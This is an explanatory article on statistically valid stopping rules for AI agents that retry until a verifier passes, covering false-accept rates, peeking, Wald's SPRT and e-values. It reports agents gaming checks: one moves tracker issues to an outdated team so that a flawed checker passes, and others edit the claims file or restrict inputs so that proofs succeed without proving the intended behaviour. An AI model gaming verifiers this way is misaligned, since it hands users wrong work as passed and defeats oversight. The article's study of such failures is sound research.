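# Statistically valid acceptance rules for agents that retry until a verifier passes

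## The retry loop and the errors it can make

An AI agent in a retry loop produces a piece of work, tests it, and tries again until something passes. Tests sometimes pass wrong work, so an agent that retries often enough can end up handing over a wrong answer. An acceptance rule decides when the loop stops and what the agent hands over. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for making decisions while data are still coming in. The question is whether it can supply an acceptance rule that keeps the chance of handing over wrong work below a fixed limit, however many times the agent retries.

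### How the loop runs

Coding agents are the clearest example of a retry loop. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and works toward a given goal. Given a task such as fixing a bug, the agent looks through the code, edits it until it compiles, runs the project's tests and reads the output. If a test fails, the error message is added to the model's input and the model proposes another edit. The loop ends when the model judges that the task is complete.

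In that version, the model that does the work also decides when the work is done. Newer tools split the two jobs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /goal command that takes a completion condition, such as all tests in a folder passing. As Anthropic describes it, a separate evaluator model reads the conversation after each turn and judges the condition met, not yet met, or impossible. If the condition is not yet met, the agent takes another turn, guided by the evaluator's stated reason. The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has already shown in the conversation. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* describes a /goal command for its agent Codex, which can then work for hours without input.

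Users can cap the number of attempts; Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example "stop after 5 tries". A cap limits the cost but does not quantify the chance that the final "met" is a mistake.

The basic loop is now common. In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers reported in JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Unattended loops are rarer, or at least harder to detect. In an April survey reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) searched 36,487 public code repositories and confirmed autonomous loops in 217 of them, or 0.59%. This is a lower bound, because a loop on a developer's own machine leaves no trace in the repository.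 People do leave agents alone on individual jobs. In *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of 7,581 code changes proposed by GitHub's Copilot agent.

### Terms and a running example

A *candidate* is the proposed output of one attempt, such as a program, proof, answer or patch. The *verifier* judges candidates and may be a test suite, a proof checker or another model. A *check* is one run of the verifier on one candidate, and it returns a pass or a fail, or sometimes a score. An *accept* is the loop's final decision to stop and output a candidate. In a loop that stops at the first pass, passing and accepting are the same event. Most better rules separate the two by treating a pass as evidence and accepting a candidate only when there is enough evidence.

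The verifier's *true-pass rate*, s, is the probability that a correct candidate passes one check. Its *false-pass rate*, f, is the probability that a wrong candidate passes one. In the running example, checks are independent, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

Real verifiers fall on both sides of these values. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking the work of agents that operate web services. A checking program that a model had written in advance passed 3.5% of failed results and 77.8% of correct ones. A model that judged each result afresh passed 31.7% of failed results and 98.6% of correct ones. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested hand-written checks on 60 work products that had been deliberately emptied of content but kept their structure, such as documents with headings and nothing beneath them. The checks passed 14 of the 60,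 or 23.3%, so an f of 0.2 is realistic.

The *error budget*, α, is the largest probability of a false accept that the user tolerates over the whole run. Here α is 0.05. Since f is four times α, a loop that accepts on the first pass exceeds the budget with a single wrong candidate, and retries raise the probability of a false accept further.

The *history* at a given check is the full record of earlier candidates, verdicts and feedback. It matters because feedback changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. In one case that Ning and colleagues traced, an agent had correctly assigned issues in a project tracker to the current Backend team. The checking program still used the identity of an older team, so it rejected the work. In response, the agent moved two issues to the old team. The program passed this incorrect result, and the loop delivered it.

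"Retry" can also mean either writing a new candidate and checking it or checking the old candidate again. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a study of agents that build whole repositories, counts edit–test cycles. Each cycle ends at the first test after at least one edit, so the count includes rounds of new work but not repeated tests. An agent in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran one test suite 22 times without writing another patch, so it checked one candidate 22 times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends logging every such repeat, because a pipeline that reruns a flaky verifier until it passes, and keeps no record, fills its accepted set with candidates that passed by chance.

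### The statistical vocabulary

A *null hypothesis* is a statement that a rule must rarely reject when the statement is true. For an acceptance rule, the sensible null is pessimistic, such as "this candidate is wrong". Accepting the candidate means rejecting that null.

A *false positive*, or *type I error*, is the rejection of a true null, which here means accepting a wrong candidate. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null when it is false, which here means accepting a correct candidate. A rule that never accepts anything has a type I error rate of zero but no power, so the two should always be reported together. In the running example, accepting after one pass gives a type I error rate of 0.2 and power of 0.9. Requiring passes on two independent checks lowers the error rate to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is within the budget for that one candidate, but also lowers power to 0.9 × 0.9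 = 0.81.

The multiplication requires *independence*, meaning that, for a given candidate, the result of one check carries no information about the result of the other. Two tests drawn separately at random from a very large collection are close to independent. If a deterministic test suite runs twice on the same program, however, the second result always matches the first, so a wrong candidate passes both times with probability 0.2.

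*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition, under which the order of the results does not affect their joint probability. Suppose a wrong program passes two of the ten tests in a pool, and the verifier draws two tests without putting the first one back. Each draw has a 0.2 chance of a pass, but both pass with probability 2/10 × 1/9, about 0.022, instead of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the draws are not independent. Pass-then-fail and fail-then-pass still have the same probability, 16/90, so the draws are exchangeable.

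Many calibration methods require only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Cho and Sun (2026) point out in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that a retry loop generally fails to meet even this condition. The agent writes its fifth attempt in response to four rejections, so swapping it with the first would change the joint distribution.

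A *stopping time* is a moment to stop that depends only on what has already happened. In Cho and Sun's description of the loop, each step t has a candidate, a score and a decision D<sub>t</sub>, which is 1 for release and 0 for continue. The decision must be computable from the record up to and including that score. The release time is the first t at which D<sub>t</sub> = 1. If none arrives before a maximum number of steps, the loop *abstains* and outputs nothing. Stopping at the first pass satisfies the definition of a stopping time, but stopping at the highest-scoring candidate of the run does not, because nobody can identify that candidate until the run is over. Later rules rely on e-processes, which are running evidence scores whose guarantee holds at every stopping time.

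### Three quantities called a false-accept rate

People use "false-accept rate" and similar terms for three different things, and an experiment in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) shows how much they can differ. Agents handled simulated retail customer-service tasks. When an agent claimed to have finished a run, a model read the end of the dialogue and could reject the result, while a hidden reference determined whether the result was correct. The model checked each of these runs once, and the agent did not retry.

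Of 229 runs, 92 were correct and 137 wrong. In six of the wrong runs the agent never claimed to have finished, which left 131 wrong results for the verifier to check. It passed 48 of them. It also passed 76 of the 92 correct ones, so the system accepted 124 results in all. The same 48 mistakes then give three rates:

- 48 of 131 checked wrong results passed, or 36.6%. This is f, and it answers a question about the verifier: how often does it miss an error put in front of it?
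- 48 of 229 runs ended in a false accept, or 21.0%. This is the probability that an error budget limits, and it answers a question about the whole system: if I start a run, how likely am I to end up with wrong work?
- 48 of 124 accepted results were wrong, or 38.7%. This answers the question of someone holding an output: how likely is it that this one is bad?

The gap between them depends on how good the agent is, which f does not reflect. The table uses the running example with one candidate and one check per run, and varies only the share of candidates that are correct.

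| Correct candidates | Wrong candidate passes (f) | Run ends in a false accept | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 66.7% |

With a strong agent, the run stays within the 5% budget despite a mediocre verifier, but with a weak agent on hard tasks and the same verifier, two of every three accepted outputs are wrong. A user who doesn't know the agent's success rate on their tasks can't assume the top row applies. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the agent has to hold even if no candidate is ever correct.

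### Three null hypotheses

A similar confusion affects the null. At least three statements can play that role in a retry loop:

- "This candidate is wrong."
- "Every candidate so far is wrong."
- "This task is infeasible", meaning that the given agent and verifier cannot produce a reliable solution to it.

Rejecting the hypothesis "this candidate is wrong" supports the claim that the current output is correct. Rejecting "every candidate so far is wrong" supports only the claim that the run has produced at least one correct candidate. Rejecting "this task is infeasible" supports a claim about what the agent and verifier can do, but they may not have done it yet.

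Suppose an agent makes five attempts at fixing a bug. The third is correct but fails its check, which happens one time in ten in the running example. The agent drops that approach, and its fifth attempt is wrong but passes. A rule that tests the null hypothesis "this candidate is wrong" must rarely accept the fifth attempt, because the null is true of it. A rule that tests "every candidate so far is wrong" may reject that null without error, because the third attempt was correct. If the loop then outputs its latest candidate, the user receives a wrong program even though the rule's guarantee holds.

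The infeasibility null is even looser. Suppose the agent can solve a task but has so far written only bad drafts. The null "every candidate so far is wrong" is then true, so a rule built on it must withhold them. But the null "this task is infeasible" is false because the agent can solve the task, so a rule built on that null can release any of the drafts.

Cho and Sun chose the infeasibility null on purpose. They did not want to penalise a system for early wrong candidates on tasks it can eventually solve, so their guarantee limits the probability of release on infeasible tasks to α. They also say that the practical target is the share of released outputs that are wrong, and that this is hard to control directly. One of their results connects the two. Let π be the share of tasks that are infeasible, p the probability of release on a feasible task, and q the share of wrong outputs among releases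 on feasible tasks. Then the wrong share among all released outputs is at most

q + (1 − q) × πα / (πα + (1 − π)p).

With half the tasks infeasible, p = 0.8, q = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 15%. Two thirds of that is q, which the guarantee does not control. Reading α as the chance of a bad output would therefore understate the bound by a factor of three.

The null "this candidate is wrong" suits a single candidate, but it covers only one candidate at a time. The two-check rule above keeps the type I error at 0.04 for each wrong candidate, but a run can contain any number of them, each with its own 4% chance of being accepted.

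## Why a fixed pass mark fails under unlimited retries

A pass mark is the standard a candidate must meet before the loop accepts it, such as one pass, two passes out of two, or a score above 0.9. The simplest loops use the same mark for every attempt. If every wrong candidate has at least some fixed chance above zero of meeting the mark, a long enough run of wrong candidates ends in a false accept, however strict the mark is.

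### How false passes add up

Suppose every candidate is wrong and each one independently passes with probability f. The loop gets through T candidates without a false accept only if all T fail, which has probability (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>. The probability of a false accept is therefore

1 − (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>.

With f = 0.2 this is 0.67 after five wrong candidates and 0.89 after ten.

A stricter pass mark slows the growth in the probability of a false accept. If a candidate must pass all k independent checks, a wrong one passes with probability 0.2<sup>k</sup> and a correct one with probability 0.9<sup>k</sup>. The last column below shows how many wrong candidates a run can contain before the probability of a false accept exceeds the 0.05 budget.

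| Passes required | Correct candidate gets through | Wrong candidate gets through | False accept within 10 wrong candidates | Within 100 | Wrong candidates the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.89 | over 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.73 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 6 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.66 | 0.0016 | 0.016 | 0.15 | 32 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.59 | 0.00032 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 160 |

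Beyond the first few rows, each extra check lets the run contain about five times as many wrong candidates, but rejects a tenth of the correct candidates that would otherwise have passed. That is a good trade, but the number in the last column is finite for every k, so no fixed k allows unlimited retries.

### When the agent learns from its failures

The calculation above assumes independent candidates and a constant f. An agent that reads error messages and revises its work violates both assumptions. Cho and Sun prove a version of the result that covers such agents.

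They consider a loop that turns each verifier score into a p-value, a number that has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less when the null hypothesis is true. The loop releases its output the first time the p-value falls to α or below. Suppose the task is infeasible and that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of this at step t is at least c<sub>t</sub>. Then the probability of a release within T steps is at least

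1 − exp(−(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>T</sub>)).

Whatever the history, the probability that the loop gets past step t without a release is at most 1 − c<sub>t</sub>, so the probability that it gets past all T steps is at most the product of these terms. Since 1 − c is never more than e<sup>−c</sup>, the product is at most exp(−(c<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>T</sub>)). The proof doesn't require independence, because each factor holds for every possible history. With every c<sub>t</sub> at 0.2, the bound implies a probability of at least 0.86 that a release occurs within ten steps, compared with exactly 0.89 (to two decimals) for independent candidates.

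The argument doesn't depend on p-values, so it applies to any pass mark that wrong candidates have at least some minimum chance of meeting. That minimum is an assumption about the agent and the verifier together. It would not hold for an agent that learned to stop producing plausible but wrong work, but nobody can count on that, and an agent that works to satisfy the verifier may well produce more of it. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) warn in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* that false acceptances may accumulate as the agent searches against a stand-in for the real standard.

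A false accept can be certain eventually even if the chance of a false pass falls with each attempt. Suppose the t-th wrong candidate passes with probability 0.2/t, so that the tenth has only a 2% chance. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a false accept is still certain eventually, though it may take many attempts. The bound is 0.44 after ten attempts and 0.78 after a thousand. If the probability is 0.2/t² instead, the chances add up to only 0.33 over an infinite run, and a false accept is no longer certain.

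### What a rule needs to survive

The two cases differ in whether the chances have a finite sum. The general result is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns whether finitely or infinitely many events in an endless sequence occur. *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (Stepanov, 2013) gives both the classical lemma, half of which requires independent events, and a 1937 version by Paul Lévy that does not. In Lévy's version, with probability one, infinitely many of the events occur exactly when their conditional probabilities, each given the events before it, add up to infinity.

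Suppose a retry loop kept going after an accept, and consider the conditional probability, at each attempt, that the candidate is wrong and meets the pass mark. If these probabilities sum to infinity, infinitely many wrong candidates will meet the mark. The real loop stops at its first accept, so it is certain to make a false accept unless it accepts a correct candidate first. Therefore, while wrong candidates keep coming, a rule can avoid a false accept under unlimited retries only if its conditional false-accept probabilities have a finite sum.

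A proof in *Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) also shows how quickly the risk of a false accept builds up. The paper adapts a 1973 result by David Freedman to a slightly different setting, but the argument carries over to a loop with a growing history. It uses a running score that starts at 1. At each attempt, let c be the chance of a false accept given the history. The score becomes 0 if a false accept occurs and is divided by 1 − c otherwise. The average multiplier is c × 0 + (1 − c) × 1/(1 − c) = 1, so the expected score stays at 1.

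If the loop has avoided a false accept while the chances have added up to s, its score is at least e<sup>s</sup>. Because the score is never negative and averages 1, the probability that it is that large is at most e<sup>−s</sup>. So by the time the chances add up to 3, the probability that the loop has avoided a false accept is at most 5%. At f = 0.2, the chances add up to 3 after 15 wrong candidates.

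If the false-accept probabilities of the individual attempts have a finite sum, a false accept is no longer certain over an endless run, but its probability can still exceed the budget α. For example, if attempt t has a false-accept probability of 0.2/t² and the candidates are independent, the probability of at least one false accept is about 0.30, six times a budget of 0.05. Keeping the sum at or below α is enough to stay within the budget, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

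The loop must therefore stop after a set number of candidates, or the rule must grow stricter as retries continue. The three-check rule in the table stays within the error budget if the loop stops after six candidates. Without a cap, the loop could require the t-th candidate to pass t + 1 independent checks. The chances of accepting a wrong first, second or third candidate are then 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016, and the full series adds up to exactly 0.05. This is a simple form of alpha-spending, which divides the error budget over successive tests. However, it often rejects correct candidates that come late. A correct tenth candidate has to pass 11 checks, which it does only 31% of the time.

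### How many accepted outputs are wrong

So far every candidate has been wrong. Most agents get some attempts right, so let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, and suppose attempts are independent and p, s and f stay the same. One attempt under the one-pass rule can then end in three ways:

- The candidate is correct and passes, with probability ps.
- The candidate is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
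- The candidate fails, and the loop starts again with exactly the same probabilities.

Failures delay the accept without affecting which kind it is. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + ps).

The share of accepted answers that are wrong does not depend on the number of retries, so an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. The share does depend on how often the agent's attempts are right. In the running example, it is 0.34 if 30% of attempts are right and 0.96 if 1% are.

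*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for resampling until a verifier accepts, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it, with s = 1, for model-written solutions that a verifier filters for training data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the version with a cap of N attempts, in which the probability of a correct output is the correct share among accepts times the probability that anything passes within N attempts. At p = 0.3, the probability of a correct output rises from 0.27 with one attempt to 0.52 with three and 0.66 with ten, where it levels off. The probability of a false accept also rises, from 0.14 to 0.27 to 0.34, because retrying turns failures into accepts in a fixed ratio of right to wrong.

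Extra checks do change the ratio. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out by how much in their Theorem 5. A candidate must pass all k of its independent checks. The odds that an accepted candidate is wrong are then

((1 − p)/p) × (f/s)<sup>k</sup>,

and the average number of attempts is 1 / (ps<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)f<sup>k</sup>). In the running example, each check multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

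| Passes required | Wrong share, p = 0.3 | Average attempts | Wrong share, p = 0.01 | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 34% | 2.4 | 96% | 4.8 |
| 2 of 2 | 10% | 3.7 | 83% | 21 |
| 3 of 3 | 2.5% | 4.5 | 52% | 66 |
| 6 of 6 | 0.03% | 6.3 | 1.2% | 186 |

Three checks seem to be enough for the stronger agent, but under the same rule more than half of the weaker agent's accepted outputs are wrong. For any fixed k, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong approaches 100% as p approaches 0. Someone who tuned the pass mark on ordinary tasks would get no warning that it was too low for a hard one.

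Theorem 5 also covers tasks of n steps in which each step builds on the last and one wrong accept spoils the result. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. At q = 2.5%, a chain of 16 steps fails a third of the time. Correcting for this takes fairly few extra checks per step when p, s and f are known and constant, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

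Many verifiers return a score, and the natural way to make them stricter is to raise the threshold. Dorner and colleagues show that this may stop reducing the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For a given p, that share depends on the ratio s/f, which can level off even as s and f both fall towards zero. If the ratio levels off at 100, 2.3% of accepted outputs are wrong for an agent with p = 0.3, but about half are wrong for an agent with p = 0.01.

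You can't tell from a short trial where the ratio will level off. Dorner and colleagues prove that, given the same results at lenient thresholds, accuracy can approach either 0% or 100% at strict ones. In one of their experiments, on a grade-school maths question, different verifiers gave similar accuracy when the loop drew few samples but diverged as it drew more.

The effect of a fixed stopping rule also varies between real coding agents. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs and used hidden tests to judge what would have happened if the agents had stopped when their own tests passed. Stopping early lowered the share of tasks Qwen3.6-27B solved by 2.8 percentage points in the SWE-agent framework and by 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent. The main difference was how often the agent went on to change a patch that had already passed. In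 SWE-agent this happened in 40% of the runs that the rule would have stopped, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

### Why late accepts are less trustworthy

The wrong share stays constant only if p does. In a mix of easy and hard tasks, p changes over successive retries because the easy tasks finish early and mostly hard ones remain.

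Suppose the agent gets 30% of attempts right on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the other half. The one-pass rule rejects an attempt with probability 0.59 on a solvable task and 0.80 on an unsolvable one. With each round, unsolvable tasks therefore make up a larger share of those still being retried.

| Attempt | Solvable tasks among those still running | Wrong share of accepts at this attempt |
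|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 42% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 23% | 75% |
| 10 | 6% | 92% |

The set of tasks still running changes between the first attempt and the tenth, but the verifier is equally reliable at both, with f constant at 0.2.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in data from an earlier generation of models. The researchers drew 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. False passes became more common as the attempt number rose. This surprised the researchers at first, since every sample was a fresh draw, but they traced it to the mix of tasks. Most tasks were either easy or hard, and the models solved the easy ones within a few attempts,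 so later attempts were mostly on hard tasks.

They also scored each run, awarding one point for a correct program and deducting points for a false pass. When the deduction was four points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. When the deduction was large enough, the best cap was zero attempts.

Their simplified model shows how fast the share of accepted programs that are wrong can rise. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of tasks in an easy group, where 87% of attempts are correct, and 42% in a hard group, where 13% are. Wrong programs pass the verifier a quarter of the time, and correct ones always pass. With these values, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 58% on the third. A single rejection raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%.

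The rise was much steeper for some models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Differences between verifiers can instead make the wrong share fall over successive attempts. Suppose p is 0.3 on every task, but the tests are lenient on half of them (f = 0.4) and strict on the rest (f = 0.05). Tasks with lenient tests finish early, so the wrong share falls from 37% at the first attempt to 21% at the fifth. Late accepts are less trustworthy when tasks differ mainly in difficulty rather than in how lenient their tests are.

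Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. In a retry loop, those 44 would make up a growing share of the answers accepted on later tries.

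A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are more likely to pass the verifier, so the model helps less than its lower error rate suggests. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models' passing programs were wrong less often. But Iyengar found, on three coding benchmarks, that the verifier's false-pass rate f rises with the model's ability. An f measured on an old model may therefore be too low for its successor.

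### Verifiers that never pass wrong work

If f is exactly zero, every term in the sum is zero and the loop can retry forever without a false accept. A very small f is nearly as good for a short run. Iyengar shows that false passes lower the probability of a correct output after N attempts by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that has the same s and no false passes. With f = 0.0001 and 100 attempts, that is at most one percentage point. With a million attempts, N × f is 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

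Formal proof checkers, programs that test whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, come closest to a false positive rate of zero. Stroebl and colleagues class them as oracles, meaning verifiers without false positives. The software around a checker can still have faults, so some users check proofs twice. Comparator, which the website of the proof language Lean lists as a June 2026 launch, runs submitted proofs in a sandbox, then exports and rechecks them independently.

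The larger risk is that the theorem differs from what the user meant, because a checker will correctly pass a proof of the wrong statement. In one experiment in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents had to prove that programs behave as specified. In 28 of 372 attempts without special guidance, the agent made forbidden additions to the file that held the claims. In some attempts, the agent restricted the program's input so that the loop inside it never ran, which made the proof easy but did not show that the program behaves as specified when the loop runs.

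How retries affect this risk depends on whether the agent can change the statement. If a person sets the statement before the first attempt and the agent cannot change it, it is either right or wrong for the whole run. If it has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of a false accept caused by a wrong statement is at most 1%, however many proofs the agent tries. If the agent can edit the statement on each attempt, every attempt adds a new chance of error, and the risk accumulates as it does with false passes.

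Writing the statement separately from the proof is therefore safer. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, did this for the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. They put a formal statement of the hypothesis, without a proof, into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mathematicians could then check that the statement expresses the hypothesis correctly, and anyone who submits a proof has to prove that exact statement.

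## Deciding about one candidate from repeated checks

If a loop's verifier is less strict than a proof checker, the loop can check the same candidate several times and accept it only when the results are convincing. The checks here are independent, as when each one runs a newly drawn random test. After each check, the loop can accept the candidate, check it again or give up. Even with a single candidate, the loop can exceed its error budget if it evaluates the results repeatedly and accepts as soon as they look good.

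### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose the loop uses an ordinary significance test. After n checks with k passes, it calculates a p-value, here the probability that a wrong candidate would pass at least k of n checks. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the loop accepts the candidate. Otherwise it runs one more check and recalculates.

If the loop ran this test once, after a number of checks set in advance, it would accept a wrong candidate at most 5% of the time. If it runs the test after every check, a wrong candidate gets another chance to pass by luck each time, and the loop accepts it the first time it passes. In the running example, the probability of accepting a wrong candidate is 8% within 10 checks and 11% within 20.

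Statisticians call this practice peeking. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022) that statisticians have warned against it since at least the 1940s, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. Peeking is still common. In a survey the paper cites, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

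Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) examined how soon the inflation becomes noticeable, and it does not take a very large number of tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives figures for a trial of two equally good treatments. If the researchers test at the 5% level at regular intervals, the probability of at least one significant result is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

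A stricter threshold controls the overall error when the number of looks is capped. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a 1.07% threshold at each of ten looks brings the overall error back to 5%. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant threshold works without a cap. The observed difference between two equal treatments, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating as data accumulate, and its largest swings slowly grow without limit, so they eventually cross any fixed threshold.

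Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, measured the effect of peeking in a simulated registry of agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and files that an agent reads when a task needs it, and a registry decides which skills to list. Each simulated exam compared an agent's scores with and without a skill on up to 600 variants of a task. When the registry reran a t-test, a standard test of an average difference, after each variant, it admitted 20.0% to 34.5% of useless skills, depending on the set-up, against a nominal rate of 5%. The same test run once, after 137 variants, admitted 4.9% in the default set-up. Checking less often helped, but a registry that checked a 95% confidence interval every ten variants still admitted 9.7% to 19.9%.

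### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The standard remedy for this problem dates from the 1940s. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which allows a decision after every observation. It compares two explanations of the results so far:

- The candidate is correct, so it passes each check with probability s.
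- The candidate is wrong, so it passes each check with probability f.

The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of the observed results under the first explanation divided by their probability under the second. L starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by s/f, and each fail multiplies it by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

The user sets two thresholds, A below 1 and B above 1. The loop accepts the candidate once L is at least B, abandons it once L is at most A, and otherwise runs another check.

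In the running example, a pass multiplies L by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a fail multiplies it by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Let B be 20, the inverse of the 0.05 error budget, and let A be 0.1.

- Two straight passes bring L to 20.25, so the loop accepts.
- If the first check fails, L drops to 0.125. Three passes bring it back up to only 11.4, so the loop needs a fourth, which takes L to 51.
- Two straight fails bring L to 0.016, so the loop abandons the candidate.

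A fail counts for more than a pass because correct candidates rarely fail, whereas wrong ones pass fairly often.

The error bounds have a short proof, which the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give. Take any sequence of results that ends in an accept. L is at least B at that point, so the sequence is at least B times as likely for a correct candidate as for a wrong one. Adding up all such sequences gives

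P(accept, if correct) ≥ B × P(accept, if wrong).

The left side is at most 1, so the probability of accepting a wrong candidate is at most 1/B. By the same argument at the lower threshold, the probability of abandoning a correct candidate is at most A. With B = 20 and A = 0.1, the bounds are 5% and 10%.

In the running example, the SPRT's actual false-accept rate is 4.3% and its false-reject rate is 3.0%. Both are lower than their bounds, mainly because L moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold, as when it goes from 11.4 to 51. Accepting after two passes out of two has a similar false-accept rate of 4% but accepts only 81% of correct candidates. The SPRT accepts 97% because it can still accept a correct candidate after one unlucky fail.

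The next table compares the likelihood ratio with the repeated significance test. For a fair comparison, the loop never gives up on a candidate under either rule. The last two columns give the probability that the loop has accepted a wrong candidate by that point.

| Checks so far | Passes needed, repeated 5% test | Passes needed, L ≥ 20 | False accept, repeated 5% test | False accept, L ≥ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
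| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6.9% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 8 | 13 | 11.1% | 4.4% |

Both rules evaluate the candidate after every check, but they require different shares of passes. As checks accumulate, the share required by the significance test falls toward 20%, the average for a wrong candidate. The likelihood ratio reaches 20 only if more than 58% of checks pass, which becomes less likely for a wrong candidate as the number of checks grows.

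### How many checks the test needs

Taking the logarithm of L turns the multiplications into a sum. A pass adds 1.50 and a fail subtracts 2.08, so a correct candidate gains 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = 1.15 per check on average. It must gain a total of log 20 = 3.00 to be accepted.

By Wald's identity, the average total at the stopping time equals the average number of checks times the average gain per check. If the loop never gives up, a correct candidate therefore needs at least 3.00/1.15 = 2.6 checks on average. The exact average is 2.8 because the last check can push the total past 3.00. With the lower threshold, the loop averages 2.6 checks for a correct candidate and 2.5 for a wrong one.

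More generally, the average number of checks is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average gain per check. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves a version of this with an error term that grows only with the square root of that logarithm. Because the threshold enters through its logarithm, cutting the error budget fiftyfold, from 0.05 to 0.001, adds only about 3.4 checks for a correct candidate.

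Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that if a test's two error rates are no higher than those of a given SPRT, it needs at least as many checks on average as the SPRT, whether the candidate is correct or wrong. Such a test therefore can't use fewer checks than the SPRT on correct candidates, on average, even if it uses more on wrong ones. In the running example, a test with a fixed number of checks needs six to match both error rates.

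The theorem requires independent, identically distributed observations and exactly two hypotheses, each with a fully specified pass rate, so a user would have to know both s and f. In practice, a user may have only an upper bound on f and little idea of s, because s depends on how often the verifier rejects the kind of correct work this agent produces. The optimality result then no longer applies, but the protection against false accepts can still hold.

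### E-values, e-processes and Ville's inequality

The generalisation starts with a bet. Suppose a gambler has $1 and bets against the null hypothesis "this candidate is wrong". Before each check, the gambler stakes everything on a ticket that pays one amount after a pass and another after a fail. The price is fair or unfavourable if the null is true, so a large gain is evidence against the null. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, use this game to explain three related definitions:

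- An *e-value* is a nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true.
- A *test martingale* is a running score that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the null is true, its expected value after the next check, given the history, equals its current value. If the expected value can also be lower, the score is a *test supermartingale*.
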